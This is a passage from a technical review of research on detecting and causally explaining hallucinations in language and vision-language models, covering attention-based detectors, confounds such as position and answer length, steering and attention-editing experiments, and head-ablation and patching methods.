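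Even so, a detector with access to position may rely on it heavily. One difficult test used hallucinated objects at positions 10 to 30 and real ones at positions 110 to 130, the reverse of the usual arrangement. An ordinary classifier was right 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. HaloProbe, which learns the effects of position separately, was right 62.3% of the time.

Half of HaloProbe's attention measurements also come from the step after the model has written the object's name. These measurements can help identify an invented object, but the attention they record came too late to cause the model to name it.

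### Errors with high attention to the image

Other researchers have found that models make errors even when attention to the image is not low. *Same Attention, Different Truths* compares words for real and invented objects in four vision-language models (two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B). Each model has a run of middle-to-late layers where attention to the image is highest. In those layers, attention to the image did not differ significantly between real and invented objects, and it was higher for both than for words that don't name objects.

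This comparison pooled words from all positions, but its result fits HaloProbe's findings. Invented objects come later, where attention is usually lower, so equal pooled averages suggest that they get somewhat more attention than real objects at the same position. Zohrabi and colleagues found this pattern in the last ten layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B when they looked at first mentions, but real and invented objects hardly differed in the first ten layers. A study's result can therefore depend on which layers it averages over.

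*Same Attention, Different Truths* also reports a test in which the researchers masked the parts of the image that had received the most attention. In one picture the model had invented a handbag while attending to folds of clothing, and masking the folds removed the handbag from the caption. In another it had invented a microwave while attending to a kitchen vent, and it still mentioned a microwave after the vent was masked. The researchers conclude that some hallucinations come from misreading an ambiguous part of the image and others from expectations about the scene.

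The handbag example suggests that the information the model extracts from a region can matter even when the amount of attention is normal. But masking changes the image as well as the attention, and it can affect other parts of the caption. When the handbag disappeared, the caption also gained a second car.

*When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou et al., 2026) traces one wrong answer through the layers of LLaVA-1.5. The model was asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body, and it answered "Yes" with a probability of 0.58. Total attention to the image stayed high while "Yes" was overtaking "No", and this attention peaked at the layer that produced the wrong answer. A lack of attention to the image can't explain this error, though attention to the wrong part of the image might.

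Cao and colleagues' wider figures are less persuasive. On a set of questions the model got wrong, the layer with the most image attention favoured the right answer only 7.7% of the time, compared with 43% for the layer with the smoothest attention map. But a layer close to the output usually agrees with the final answer, so on these questions it will usually be wrong regardless of its attention. To show that high attention goes with error, they would need the same figures for questions the model answered correctly.

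### Signals that change direction

If heads do different jobs, a hallucination might raise image attention in some and lower it in others. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, examined this possibility in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. For each head, they measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output, then compared these shares between hallucinated and faithful words.

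For most of these shares, the direction of the association with hallucination was inconsistent. Within a single model and dataset, more attention to a given source went with hallucination in some heads and with faithfulness in others. The direction for image attention also reversed between captioning COCO photographs and answering POPE's yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, so a rule such as "more image attention means fewer hallucinations" would hold for only one of the two tasks.

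The researchers found a more stable pattern when they compared each head's attention on hallucinated words with its "faithful role", the average way it divides its attention on faithful words. Departures from these roles pointed in similar directions in separate halves of the data, with cosine similarities between 0.757 and 0.996, where 1 would mean an identical direction. The 10% of heads with the largest departures in one half accounted for 21% to 33% of the total departure in the other half, compared with 10% to 12% by chance.

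Wang and colleagues checked whether position could explain this. They matched each hallucinated word to a faithful word at a nearby position, and then removed each head's normal attention trend over the output. Both measures of repeatability changed by only about 0.03. A simple linear classifier using the departures reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.985. As with HaloProbe, the pattern across heads remained informative even though the average was misleading.

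The researchers write that their evidence can't show whether the departures cause hallucinations, respond to them, or reflect a partial attempt at self-correction. The yes-or-no questions allow a firmer conclusion. The researchers ran the model twice on each question, once with "Yes" supplied as the answer and once with "No", so that one answer was right and the other wrong. The two runs are identical until the answer enters the input, so no detector could tell them apart from the earlier attention weights. The classifier must be using attention from after that point, which means that on this task the signal is a response to an answer the researchers supplied.

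A causal role is more plausible in the captions, because the model chose the words itself. If the researchers measured attention at the same point, the attention they measured still came too late to cause the word in question. But a similar departure might already have been present one step earlier and could have contributed to the choice of that word.

### Answer length

Answer length is an obvious possible confound in text-only models too. Van Dijk tested how well length alone predicts correct answers from Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA and found an AUROC of 0.36. Van Dijk treats this as a weak reverse correlation, but it means that longer answers predict errors with an AUROC of 0.64, where chance is 0.5.

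Longer answers to TriviaQA questions were wrong more often, perhaps because the model adds detail or changes course when it doesn't know the answer. The marking scheme probably doesn't explain this, because it counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted name, which gave longer answers more chances to be marked right.

Length also enters van Dijk's divergence directly, because log T − H rises with the number of readable tokens T when the entropy H stays the same. Each new word in the answer adds 1 to T. Suppose the prompt has 40 tokens and a head always puts all its weight on one token, so that H is always 0. Over a two-token answer, its average divergence is about 3.73. Over a 30-token answer, it is about 4.00. The head has done the same thing throughout, but it gets a higher score on the longer answer, which is also more likely to be wrong. (A head that spreads its attention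 evenly would score 0 in both cases, so the effect of length varies from head to head.)

This could explain part of van Dijk's finding that extreme values of the divergence were higher in wrong answers. It is unlikely to explain all of the detector's performance, since the AUROC on the same model and dataset was 0.835 in the main experiment, well above 0.64. Van Dijk scored length separately but did not compare right and wrong answers of the same length, which would show how much of the attention signal remains once length is fixed.

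### Signals that appear before the answer

The timing of a signal can rule out some explanations for it. Van Dijk also computed the divergence over the prompt alone, before the model had written anything. A probe on these values reached an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 for the answer alone and 0.822 for the prompt and answer together.

A signal measured on the prompt can't be a reaction to a wrong word in the answer, because the model hasn't generated the answer yet. This rules out one form of reverse causation, but the signal could still be a reaction to errors in earlier layers.

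The attention signal and hallucinations may also share a common cause. One candidate is question difficulty, since a probe may learn to recognise hard questions from the attention they produce. Van Dijk suggests that ambiguous prompts or missing context may be responsible, which would be another common cause. A classifier that reads only the question's words would be a useful comparison. If it also scored about 0.77, the attention signal might reflect only the question's difficulty.

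The higher score during the answer is just as hard to interpret. It might come from attention that helps to produce the wrong words, or from the effect of words the model has already written. Van Dijk averages over the whole answer, which mixes the two. A causal account of a wrong date, for example, would need to measure the attention just before the date and exclude everything after it.

### Clues in the test material

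Sometimes the benchmark introduces the third variable. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) evaluated 22 detection methods on six datasets and up to 12 language models. They report that four of the datasets place both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A detector might then learn to distinguish the two kinds of answer by their wording, without using any information about the model's uncertainty.

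They measured this risk with a baseline that compares the wording of the answers and has no access to the model. It reached the following AUROCs:

| Dataset | Subject | AUROC of the text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | General questions | 0.98 |
| Legal | Court cases | 0.89 |
| MedHallu | Medicine | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.69 |

On the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, the baseline was close to 0.5. All 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which contains answers based on supplied documents. On HaluBench, the methods that needed no labels were near chance, but two classifiers trained on upper-layer hidden states (the residual stream at a given layer) reached about 0.91.

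Most of the methods in PARALLAX use hidden states, not attention, so these results don't show that the attention detectors fail in the same way. The concern does apply to attention studies that used HaluEval's ready-made answers. If hallucinated answers differ in length or phrasing, attention will differ too, because the heads are processing different text. The concern applies less directly to van Dijk's TruthfulQA experiment, where the prompt listed several possible answers in random order and the label depended on which one the model chose. A difference in wording between the options therefore couldn't reveal the label by itself.

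Two methods can have the same AUROC while using different information and making different mistakes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu therefore go too far in *PARALLAX* when they argue that a method that scores about the same as the text baseline isn't detecting hallucination. A better check would test whether the internal signal still helps among answers that the text baseline can't separate. The baseline's published formula also omits a step that the actual procedure must include, because the formula gives only one similarity score for each pair of answers, and a single score can't rank the hallucinated answer above the correct one.

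The RAGTruth result is also uncertain because the test set had only about 100 answers, a fifth of the 500 used. With so few, an AUROC can easily be off by 0.12 in either direction. Scores from 0.43 to 0.57 are consistent with chance, but they don't rule out a weak signal.

### Signals in a model that did not write the answer

The detector in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) uses activations from an open model as it reads text that another model wrote. The text already exists when the open model reads it, so nothing that happens in the open model can have caused an error in the text.

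The HaluBench results in *PARALLAX* may also come from models processing answers they did not generate. A classifier on hidden states averaged an AUROC of 0.879 across 12 models, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu list only one set of 500 answers, 250 of them hallucinated. This suggests that all 12 models read the same answers, in which case at least 11 of them did not generate those answers. The yes-or-no part of the Role-Break study is similar, because the researchers chose the answers and the model only processed them.

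The activations of a model reading text it didn't write could reveal errors in that text, because the model may encode the right answer, detect that a claim doesn't match the document, or respond to odd phrasing. The writing model also processes its own words as it generates them, so its activations could reveal errors in the same way. A detector that works on the writer's attention might therefore be picking up only this kind of recognition, and nothing about how the error arose.

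None of this rules out the generating model's attention as a cause of the error. Its heads might fail to retrieve a fact, and a second model might then detect the resulting mistake. Researchers could narrow the possibilities by running the same detector on both models' activations for the same text. If the generating model's activations were much more informative, particularly before the wrong word appeared, the difference would have to come from something that can't be seen in the finished text. Even then, the detector could be picking up something inside the generating model that correlates with the error without causing it.

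### Changing the prompt

Researchers can go beyond observation by changing the prompt and checking whether attention and errors change together. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) added text to TruthfulQA questions over 15 rounds. The added text was relevant but contained some subtle errors in one version, and was irrelevant or misleading in the other. They tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compared each model's attention with the added text to its attention on the original question.

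Hallucinations became more common as the text accumulated. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 86% after the first round to 92% after the last with relevant text, and from 94% to 100% with irrelevant text. Attention moved further from its starting point over the same rounds. Wei and colleagues describe their results as "causal evidence that context-induced representation drift heightens hallucination risk".

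The experiment intervenes on the prompt rather than directly on attention. It can show that added text changes both attention and the error rate, but not that the change in attention causes the change in errors, because the new text also gives the model false statements to repeat and changes every other computation. The added text is again a common cause of both changes, though here the researchers control it.

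A larger rise in attention entropy didn't always come with more hallucinations, either. In Llama3-8B, attention spread out more after 15 rounds of relevant text (entropy rose by 1.46) than after 15 rounds of irrelevant text (1.13), but the hallucination rate was lower (90% versus 100%).

The main measure of changed attention may also reflect little more than prompt length. Wei and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed log 2 (about 0.693 with natural logarithms) and reaches that limit when two attention patterns have no tokens in common. To compare a short prompt with a longer one, they padded the short pattern with values close to zero. A head that always spreads its attention evenly would then score 0.53 if the prompt grew from 10 tokens to 100, and 0.67 if it grew to 1,000.

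The divergence starts at about 0.675 and levels off at 0.691 in every model. From the third round, the values for the two Qwen models agree to within 0.0001. This may be because models in the same family split text into tokens in the same way, so their prompts have the same length. The levelling off is more simply explained by the measure nearly reaching its maximum than by "attention locking", which Wei and colleagues describe as a point after which hallucinations become hard to correct.

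There are also reasons to doubt the hallucination rates. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that only 50 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions were used. With 50 questions, the rise from 86% to 92% would be three extra wrong answers. Two complete rows of results for Llama3-8B are identical to those for Qwen2.5-1.5B. From the seventh round on, the similarity between the models' answers and the reference answers is the same to four decimal places for all six models, which is very unlikely if each model wrote its own answers. The graded text may have included the context the researchers added, which was the same for every model. If so, some of the recorded hallucinations came from that context.

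Better grading would make the link between the prompt and the errors more reliable, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of attention. To do that, researchers have to change the attention while keeping the prompt fixed.

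## Experiments that steer activations or edit attention weights

Researchers can change a model's internal state while leaving the prompt and the trained parameters alone. One way is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream:

r ← r + αv

The vector v usually comes from a detector. It is the direction along which activations for hallucinated answers differ from those for correct ones, and α sets the size and sign of the shift along it. If the shift changes the hallucination rate, the component of the activations along v affects hallucination. That component need not come from attention, since attention heads and feed-forward blocks both write to the residual stream.

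Attention editing is more specific because it changes a head's weights and leaves the values as they were, so it tests whether the model's output depends on where the head reads. In the earlier example, head A had weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and made the model write "Paris". If a researcher sets both weights to 0.5, the head outputs (2, 2), the stream moves from (1, 2) to (3, 4), and the model writes "Rome". The edit also reduces the norm of the head's output from 3.16 to 2.83, so changing the weights changes both direction and norm.

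### A steering experiment that corrected nothing

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, trained probes on the residual streams of seven models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B, using 500 TriviaQA questions. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. They added this vector at the layer where the probe worked best, at the last position before the model began its answer. They tried strengths of one, two and three standard deviations in both directions. None of the 42 combinations of model, strength and direction turned a wrong answer into a right one.

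Roy and colleagues conclude that the direction is not a "causal control point" under this kind of steering. They concede that the steering may instead have been badly calibrated, and that they can't distinguish between the two explanations with their data.

There are reasons for caution beyond those in the paper. A steered answer counted as corrected only if it matched the reference answer, so a model that switched to "I don't know" would have stopped hallucinating but still scored zero. The experiment also used the same vector for every question, so the vector couldn't supply the specific name each answer needed, such as that of an author or a river. At best, it could change the model's general behaviour, such as by making it more likely to decline to answer. GPT-2 Small got only about 12% of the TriviaQA questions right, so many of its errors probably came from facts it never learned, which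 steering couldn't supply.

A more basic problem is that Roy and colleagues don't report how many answers steering changed, if any, or how many right answers it made wrong. Without this manipulation check, zero corrections could mean that the vector was too weak to alter the text, that it was strong enough to turn the text into gibberish, or that the code never applied it. The last explanation is plausible because the researchers found and worked around silent failures in the software that reads activations, but the paper describes no equivalent check on the software that changes them.

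This is more worrying because the correction rate was still 0% in a robustness test with random sampling, where the model draws each word according to its probability. Even without steering, a model that samples its answers should occasionally get the right one on a second attempt. The lack of any corrections would make sense if steering turned the output into gibberish, or if steering had no effect and the steered and unsteered runs used the same random seed.

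The intervention was also narrow, changing only one layer and one position at a time. In a second test, the researchers moved it to the final layer. Since no later layer could process the change, it could directly affect only the first token of the answer.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. According to the text, a simple measure of the model's confidence in its own words beat the probe by 0.157 AUROC for Pythia-6.9B and 0.087 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the results table gives gaps of 0.101 and 0.081. Qwen's accuracy is 61% in one place and 64.1% in another. For all seven models, the table's accuracies match those from pooling the TriviaQA questions with 52 much easier ones, which the researchers say they excluded from the main analysis. If the table's AUROCs come from the same pool, a detector could have improved its score by telling easy questions from hard ones. The confidence measure still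 beat the probe for the five largest models in both sets of figures.

The probe's remaining advantage is that it works before the model writes anything. Roy and colleagues found that, in some of the larger models, its AUROC was higher before the first word than four words later. In Pythia-1.4B, this difference is not significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, although they say it is. The p-value is 0.012, and with seven tests the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

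### Gains from steering head outputs

An older method, inference-time intervention (Li et al., 2023), had more success, with reported gains on TruthfulQA. It shifts the outputs of a limited number of attention heads along directions associated with true answers as the model writes each word.

Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *HICD*, reran the method on two newer models as a comparison for their own. They used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and also FACTOR, a test in which the model must pick the factual continuation of a passage. These were the scores before and after steering:

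| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, best answer ranked first | 39.3 → 41.4 | 49.7 → 51.2 |
| TruthfulQA, probability on true answers | 56.9 → 59.8 | 63.2 → 65.8 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 61.0 → 61.1 | 59.3 → 60.9 |
| FACTOR, news | 74.5 → 72.6 | 74.2 → 73.3 |

The gains in the first row amount to about 17 and 12 extra correct answers out of 817. On news passages, both models got slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, because the method learns its directions from TruthfulQA. The directions don't seem to control truthfulness in general.

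These gains don't contradict the result in *Detection Without Correction*. Inference-time intervention acts on several heads and throughout the answer. The rerun also let the model choose from listed answers, so steering only had to change which one it chose. Roy and colleagues required the model to produce the right answer without such a list.

Neither experiment tests whether the heads attend to the right tokens. Inference-time intervention changes a head's output in the same way even if the head attended to irrelevant tokens.

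### Scrambling the heads that copy from documents

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) edited the attention of Llama-2-7B-chat as it answered from retrieved documents. The obvious function of attention heads in this task is to bring the relevant words from the document to the answer.

They started with a correlation. For each head, they took the 10% of document tokens that received the most attention and measured how similar those tokens' final-layer activations were to that of the word being written. This "external context score" was higher for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. This count is less impressive than it sounds because every head's score uses the same final-layer activation for the written word. A word that departs from the document can therefore lower the score of almost every head, regardless of what the individual heads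 did.

Sun and colleagues selected 32 "copying heads", whose trained matrices tend to make the model repeat the tokens they attend to. They replaced these heads' attention scores, before the softmax, with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. As a control, they did the same to the nearest unselected heads in the same layers. They then measured the model's loss on truthful answers, which rises when the model gives the words of those answers less probability. Randomising the copying heads' scores changed the loss significantly more than randomising those of the control heads.

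"Random attention" is a slightly misleading name for this edit. With 500 tokens, the largest random weight would typically be only 2% or 3%, so the edit mostly spreads a head's attention thinly over all of them.

The control rules out the objection that any disturbance in those layers would have done the same damage, but the copying heads may have received a bigger disturbance. Scrambling a head's attention changes its output a lot if the head concentrates on one word, but hardly at all if it already spreads its attention evenly. A stricter control would compare heads whose outputs changed by the same amount.

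Loss also doesn't measure hallucination directly. If an edit halves the probability of every word in a truthful answer, the loss per word rises by log 2, about 0.69, whether the model now prefers a false date, an equally accurate paraphrase or nonsense. Sun and colleagues showed that Llama's truthful answers depend on where these heads attend, but they didn't show how often the model would invent something when the heads fail.

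These interventions don't show whether the heads fail when Llama hallucinates on its own, which Sun and colleagues examined separately. For each hallucination, they found the passage that had received the most attention and asked GPT-4o whether the answer conflicted with it. It did in 77.5% of cases. Since the model had usually attended to the right part of the document, they conclude that most of these errors arise because the model loses the information after the heads have read it.

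The 77.5% figure should be compared with how often the heads find the right passage when the model answers truthfully. If that rate is also 78%, selecting the wrong passage explains almost none of the hallucinations. If it is 95%, selecting the wrong passage could explain a fair number. Even so, 77.5% is hard to reconcile with the idea that models usually select the wrong passage when they hallucinate.

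### Spreading attention out to induce errors

HICD, the method that Jiang and colleagues designed, makes a model worse on purpose. It uses gradients to find heads that matter for a task's right answers, and gives each of them perfectly even attention, with a weight of 1/n on each of n readable tokens. It then compares the damaged model's predictions with the original's and favours answers that the damage made less likely:

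p(answer) ∝ p_original^(1+α) / p_dispersed^α

With α above 0, this helps only if dispersing attention tends to lower the probability of right answers. It helped on several tests. When Jiang and colleagues dispersed 30 heads, about 3% of the total, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 84.2% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene. With 70 heads dispersed, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 55.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with a relevant fact supplied.

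These scores are indirect evidence that dispersed attention is sufficient to produce errors, because they measure the combined predictions. Jiang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the dispersed model by itself alongside these scores, which would be the direct test. Choosing an implausible continuation on HellaSwag is also different from inventing a fact.

On TruthfulQA the experiment points the other way. The best setting there was α = −6, which turns the formula into

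p(answer) ∝ p_dispersed⁶ / p_original⁵

With the negative value, the method favours answers that dispersal made more likely. Suppose the original model gives 60% to a false answer and 40% to the true one, while the dispersed model gives 50% to each. The combination gives the true answer 88%. For this to improve the scores, dispersing attention must have tended to shift probability towards the truth. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the negative value gives priority to the "hallucinated" output, which implies that this output was the less hallucinated of the two on these questions, though they don't say so. TruthfulQA is full of popular misconceptions, and heads that are good at retrieving what people usually say may well retrieve them.

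The improvement was uneven. The probability LLaMA-7B assigned to true answers rose from 41.2% to 53.7%, but it ranked the best answer first only 1.8 percentage points more often. Llama-2-7B's rate of ranking the best answer first fell from 28.5% to 24.0%.

When Jiang and colleagues dispersed attention in heads selected for other tasks, HellaSwag scores still rose by 2.8 to 5.8 points, compared with 6.6 points for heads selected on HellaSwag itself. Much of the benefit therefore comes from dispersing attention in heads that are important in general. A comparison with randomly chosen heads from the same layers would show how much comes from dispersing attention in any heads at all.

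The results are also sensitive to a setting that controls how much the selection of heads depends on the difference between right and wrong answers. Raising it from 20 to 30, with the same number of heads, cut HellaSwag accuracy from 84.2% to 74.9%, which is below the unmodified model. The method may depend on finding exactly the right heads. But Jiang and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each test and report the best results, so some of the gains may not hold on new questions.

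### Turning attention to the image up and down

The edits so far made attention less informative, but researchers have also tried to improve it in vision-language models. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, increased attention to the image in some runs and to the text in others. More attention to the image led to shorter captions with fewer invented objects, while more attention to the text led to longer captions with more of them. These results show that not every disturbance of attention has the same effect on hallucination.

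This part of the study measures the effect crudely, counting each caption as +1 if its hallucination score fell and −1 otherwise. A caption with no hallucinations before or after the edit therefore counts against the intervention. The result indicates whether the edit tended to reduce hallucination, but not by how much.

For sizes, one has to look at the full method, named Owl. It runs the model once with image attention raised and text attention lowered, and once the other way round, and then favours words that are likelier in the first run. The researchers tested it on 500 photographs from MS COCO. The table compares it with ordinary greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next word:

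| Model | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.4% → 26.2% | 16.4% → 8.1% | 108.7 → 98.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.2% → 21.2% | 8.8% → 6.2% | 79.5 → 73.6 |
| Shikra | 51.9% → 29.3% | 16.9% → 9.7% | 118.9 → 108.2 |

These reductions are large, but they are the best of 20 runs and reflect the benefits of both contrasting the two runs and editing attention. The captions also became 7% to 10% shorter. Since invented objects tend to come late in a caption, some of the improvement, though probably not most of it, could come from stopping earlier. If LLaVA mentions objects at a steady rate, shortening could explain the whole fall from 16.4% to 8.1% only if about 95% of the mentions it removed were of invented objects.

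Owl largely preserved LLaVA's ability to answer questions about images. LLaVA's score fell from 80.0 to 78.2 on VQAv2, a general test of this ability, but rose from 48.8 to 52.5 on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people.

The exact edit is less clear. Owl is supposed to intervene more strongly in layers where the image receives too little attention relative to the text, but the published formula adds a negative adjustment in those layers, which weakens the intervention. This may be a misprint, but anyone reproducing the experiment would need to check the code.

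Owl's success is compatible with the HaloProbe finding that attention to the image is about equal for real and invented objects at the same position in a caption. An intervention can reduce errors without reversing their cause. Extra attention to the image may help even a model whose errors have another source, such as a tendency to mention forks whenever there is a plate.

Alternatively, Owl may have reversed the cause. It raises image attention throughout the caption, which may counteract the gradual fading that HaloProbe could have missed. To separate these explanations, researchers could raise attention only at the step where the model names an invented object in some runs, and only at the steps before it in others. If fading causes the hallucinations, raising attention at the earlier steps should reduce them.

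### Causes outside attention

Researchers have also altered activations with some success. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "concepts" from a large learned dictionary. They had Gemma 2B-IT summarise 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). The concepts active at layer 11 while Gemma processed an article predicted 27% of the variation in these scores.

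They then set the ten most predictive concepts, out of 16,384, to zero and had Gemma write the summaries again. Among the 252 most hallucinated summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

The drop in scores is an intervention effect, but some of it may come from how the summaries were selected. The experiment used only the worst quarter, whose scores were already close to the maximum, so almost any change that makes Gemma write a different summary will tend to lower the score. Silencing ten other equally active concepts would show how much of the drop is specific to the original ten. The edit also replaced Gemma's real activations with the autoencoder's approximation, so a fair comparison needs a run that uses the approximation with all its concepts intact.

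If the effect is real, it doesn't rule out attention as an explanation, because heads are the only components of a transformer that move information from one token's position to another. Suresh and colleagues suppressed the concepts while the model was reading the article. Except at the last token before the summary, the change could reach the summary only through heads in later layers. Those heads may have attended to different words or copied different information from the same words. In the second case, measuring only attention weights would not reveal the change.

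Feed-forward blocks are a more serious alternative explanation, because they can change the answer at the position where the model is writing, after the heads have acted. Suppose head A has moved the stream to (4, 3), which favours "Paris". If a later feed-forward block adds (0, 2), the stream becomes (4, 5) and the model wrongly writes "Rome", even though the head read the right word and copied it correctly.

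Sun and colleagues' results fit this account. Late feed-forward blocks changed the model's predictions more in hallucinated answers than in truthful ones. Multiplying the outputs of the five blocks most associated with hallucination by ten changed the loss on truthful answers significantly more than doing the same to blocks in adjacent layers. But a tenfold increase is far outside the model's normal behaviour, and the selected blocks may have had more influence on the next word to begin with.

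When the detector built by Sun and colleagues flags a word, their proposed repair amplifies the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward blocks at the same time. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful, but either change alone could have been enough, so the result doesn't show which component is responsible for hallucinations. The two causes may also be connected, if feed-forward blocks fill in a familiar answer mainly when the heads have copied too little from the document.

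Recognition of a name comes earlier in the process, and Ferrando and colleagues' experiments left open whether it affects the answer through attention or by a separate route. Researchers could test this by steering recognition while holding attention fixed. Suppose steering alone raises the hallucination rate from 35% to 55%, but only to 50% when they fix the later heads' attention weights at their values from the unsteered run, and only to 40% when they fix those heads' entire outputs. If the effects add up, 5 of the 20 points come from changes in the attention weights, 10 from changes in the information the heads copy, and 5 from routes that bypass those heads.

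## How head ablation works and when it supports a causal claim

Head ablation replaces a head's whole output while the model runs, so later layers no longer receive what the head computed from the prompt. Editing the head's attention weights only changes where the head reads from, and it still passes information forward. If ablating the head changes the model's answers, a later part of the model was using that head's output.

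Researchers run the model on a discovery set of examples once for each head, ablating that head by replacing its output, and select the heads whose ablation changes the answers most. They can also select heads for another reason, such as a signal that predicts hallucinations. They then ablate the selected heads on held-out examples and compare the effect with that of ablating similar heads they did not select.

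Testing the selected heads on held-out examples helps rule out chance. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads. If none of them had any effect, the five highest measurements would still average about two standard deviations above zero from noise alone. On new examples, the same five heads would average roughly zero.

### Removing one head and only that head

To remove a head, a researcher has to replace its slice of the layer's concatenated head outputs before the output projection, because after the projection every number in the layer's output is a sum over all the heads.

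Suppose a layer contains only heads A and B from the earlier example, with outputs (3, 1) and (0.3, 0.1). Together they move the stream from (1, 2) to (4.3, 3.1), and "Paris" leads "Rome" by 1.2. Removing B correctly leaves a layer output of (3, 1), and the lead shrinks to 1. If a program instead zeroes the second half of the layer's finished output, that output becomes (3.3, 0) and the lead grows to 2.3. Head B then appears to work against "Paris", although B slightly supports that answer.

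Huang found this mistake in an existing program and measured its effects in GPT-2 Small. The model saw four common words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang ablated each head with both the faulty and the correct method on 100 discovery examples and recorded how much the log-probability of the right word fell. The two methods' results were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again did not overlap.

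An ablation study with this error would give precise figures for the wrong intervention. A short test can catch the error by checking that the intervention zeroes the chosen slice of the projection's input, leaves the other slices unchanged, and has no effect once switched off.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers also have to decide what to put in place of the head's output, and each choice creates a different counterfactual. Suppose head A writes (3, 1) on the current prompt and on 80% of a reference set of prompts, but (1, 3) on the other 20%. With the stream again at (1, 2) and no other head acting, the choices have these effects:

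| Ablation | Replacement | Stream afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (4, 3) | Paris leads by 1 |
| Zero | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | Rome leads by 1 |
| Mean | (2.6, 1.4) | (3.6, 3.4) | Paris leads by 0.2 |
| Resample, 80% of draws | (3, 1) | (4, 3) | Paris leads by 1 |
| Resample, 20% of draws | (1, 3) | (2, 5) | Rome leads by 3 |

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) argue that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant term. They also found that the method gave noisy results.

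Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set, whatever the prompt. This removes the information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. In the table, the head's average output still favours "Paris", and the answer doesn't change.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output the same head produces on another prompt. The replacement is therefore always an output the head can produce, whereas an average of its outputs may not be.

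The choice of reference set, the examples over which a head's output is averaged, matters as much as the ablation method. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They averaged head outputs over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. If they had averaged over the original sentences, a head that encodes the fact that one name occurs twice would have kept that signal, because every original sentence repeats a name. Similarly, if a researcher studying hallucination averages a head's output over hallucinated answers only, any faulty signal the head writes on all of them will survive the ablation.

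### Activation patching and path patching

When researchers choose the other prompt deliberately, resample ablation becomes activation patching. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying in a component's output from a run on "The Louvre is in" moves the answer towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Copying from a run on an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead finds components that carry information about the language.

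Both English prompts call for a place. A component that only signals "the answer is a place" would produce the same output in both runs, so activation patching would miss it, even though deleting it might ruin the answer. Patching finds only the components that carry the difference between two particular prompts, and other components may be just as necessary.

To study wrong dates, a researcher could patch between two documents that differ only in a date. This would find the heads that carry the date while giving later layers fairly normal inputs. It would not find the heads that make the model use the document at all.

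An ordinary patch can affect everything downstream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the effect to a chosen route. They ran the model on a sentence and on a variant with different names, and saved each head's output. They then reran the original sentence, passed one head's output from the variant to a chosen target, and held the other heads on the way at their original outputs. The change affected only the target and the layers after it.

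This showed each head's direct effect on the answer when the target was the model's final output. Three "name mover" heads copied "Mary" to the output, and two other heads made it less likely. Wang and colleagues then made the name movers' queries the target and found four earlier heads that turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Deleting those four heads might also have made the answer worse, but it would not have shown that they affected the answer through the name movers' attention.

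### Effects that accuracy hides

Huang also shows how the choice of measure can hide an effect. GPT-2 Small got 0% of a set of simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. If the right word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while that of the next most likely word rises to 0.4, accuracy stays the same.

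The log-probability of the right answer averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on addition, so it can still rise or fall in both cases. In the example just given, it falls by 0.59. Huang therefore used log-probability to select and test the heads.

Hallucination rates have the same floors and ceilings, because each answer gets a yes-or-no label and a change affects the rate only if it flips a label. But log-probability can't replace the label, since the right answer can lose probability to a harmless paraphrase or to "I don't know". A study of hallucination therefore needs log-probability to detect small effects and the label to show that those effects concern hallucination.

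### Matched controls and specificity

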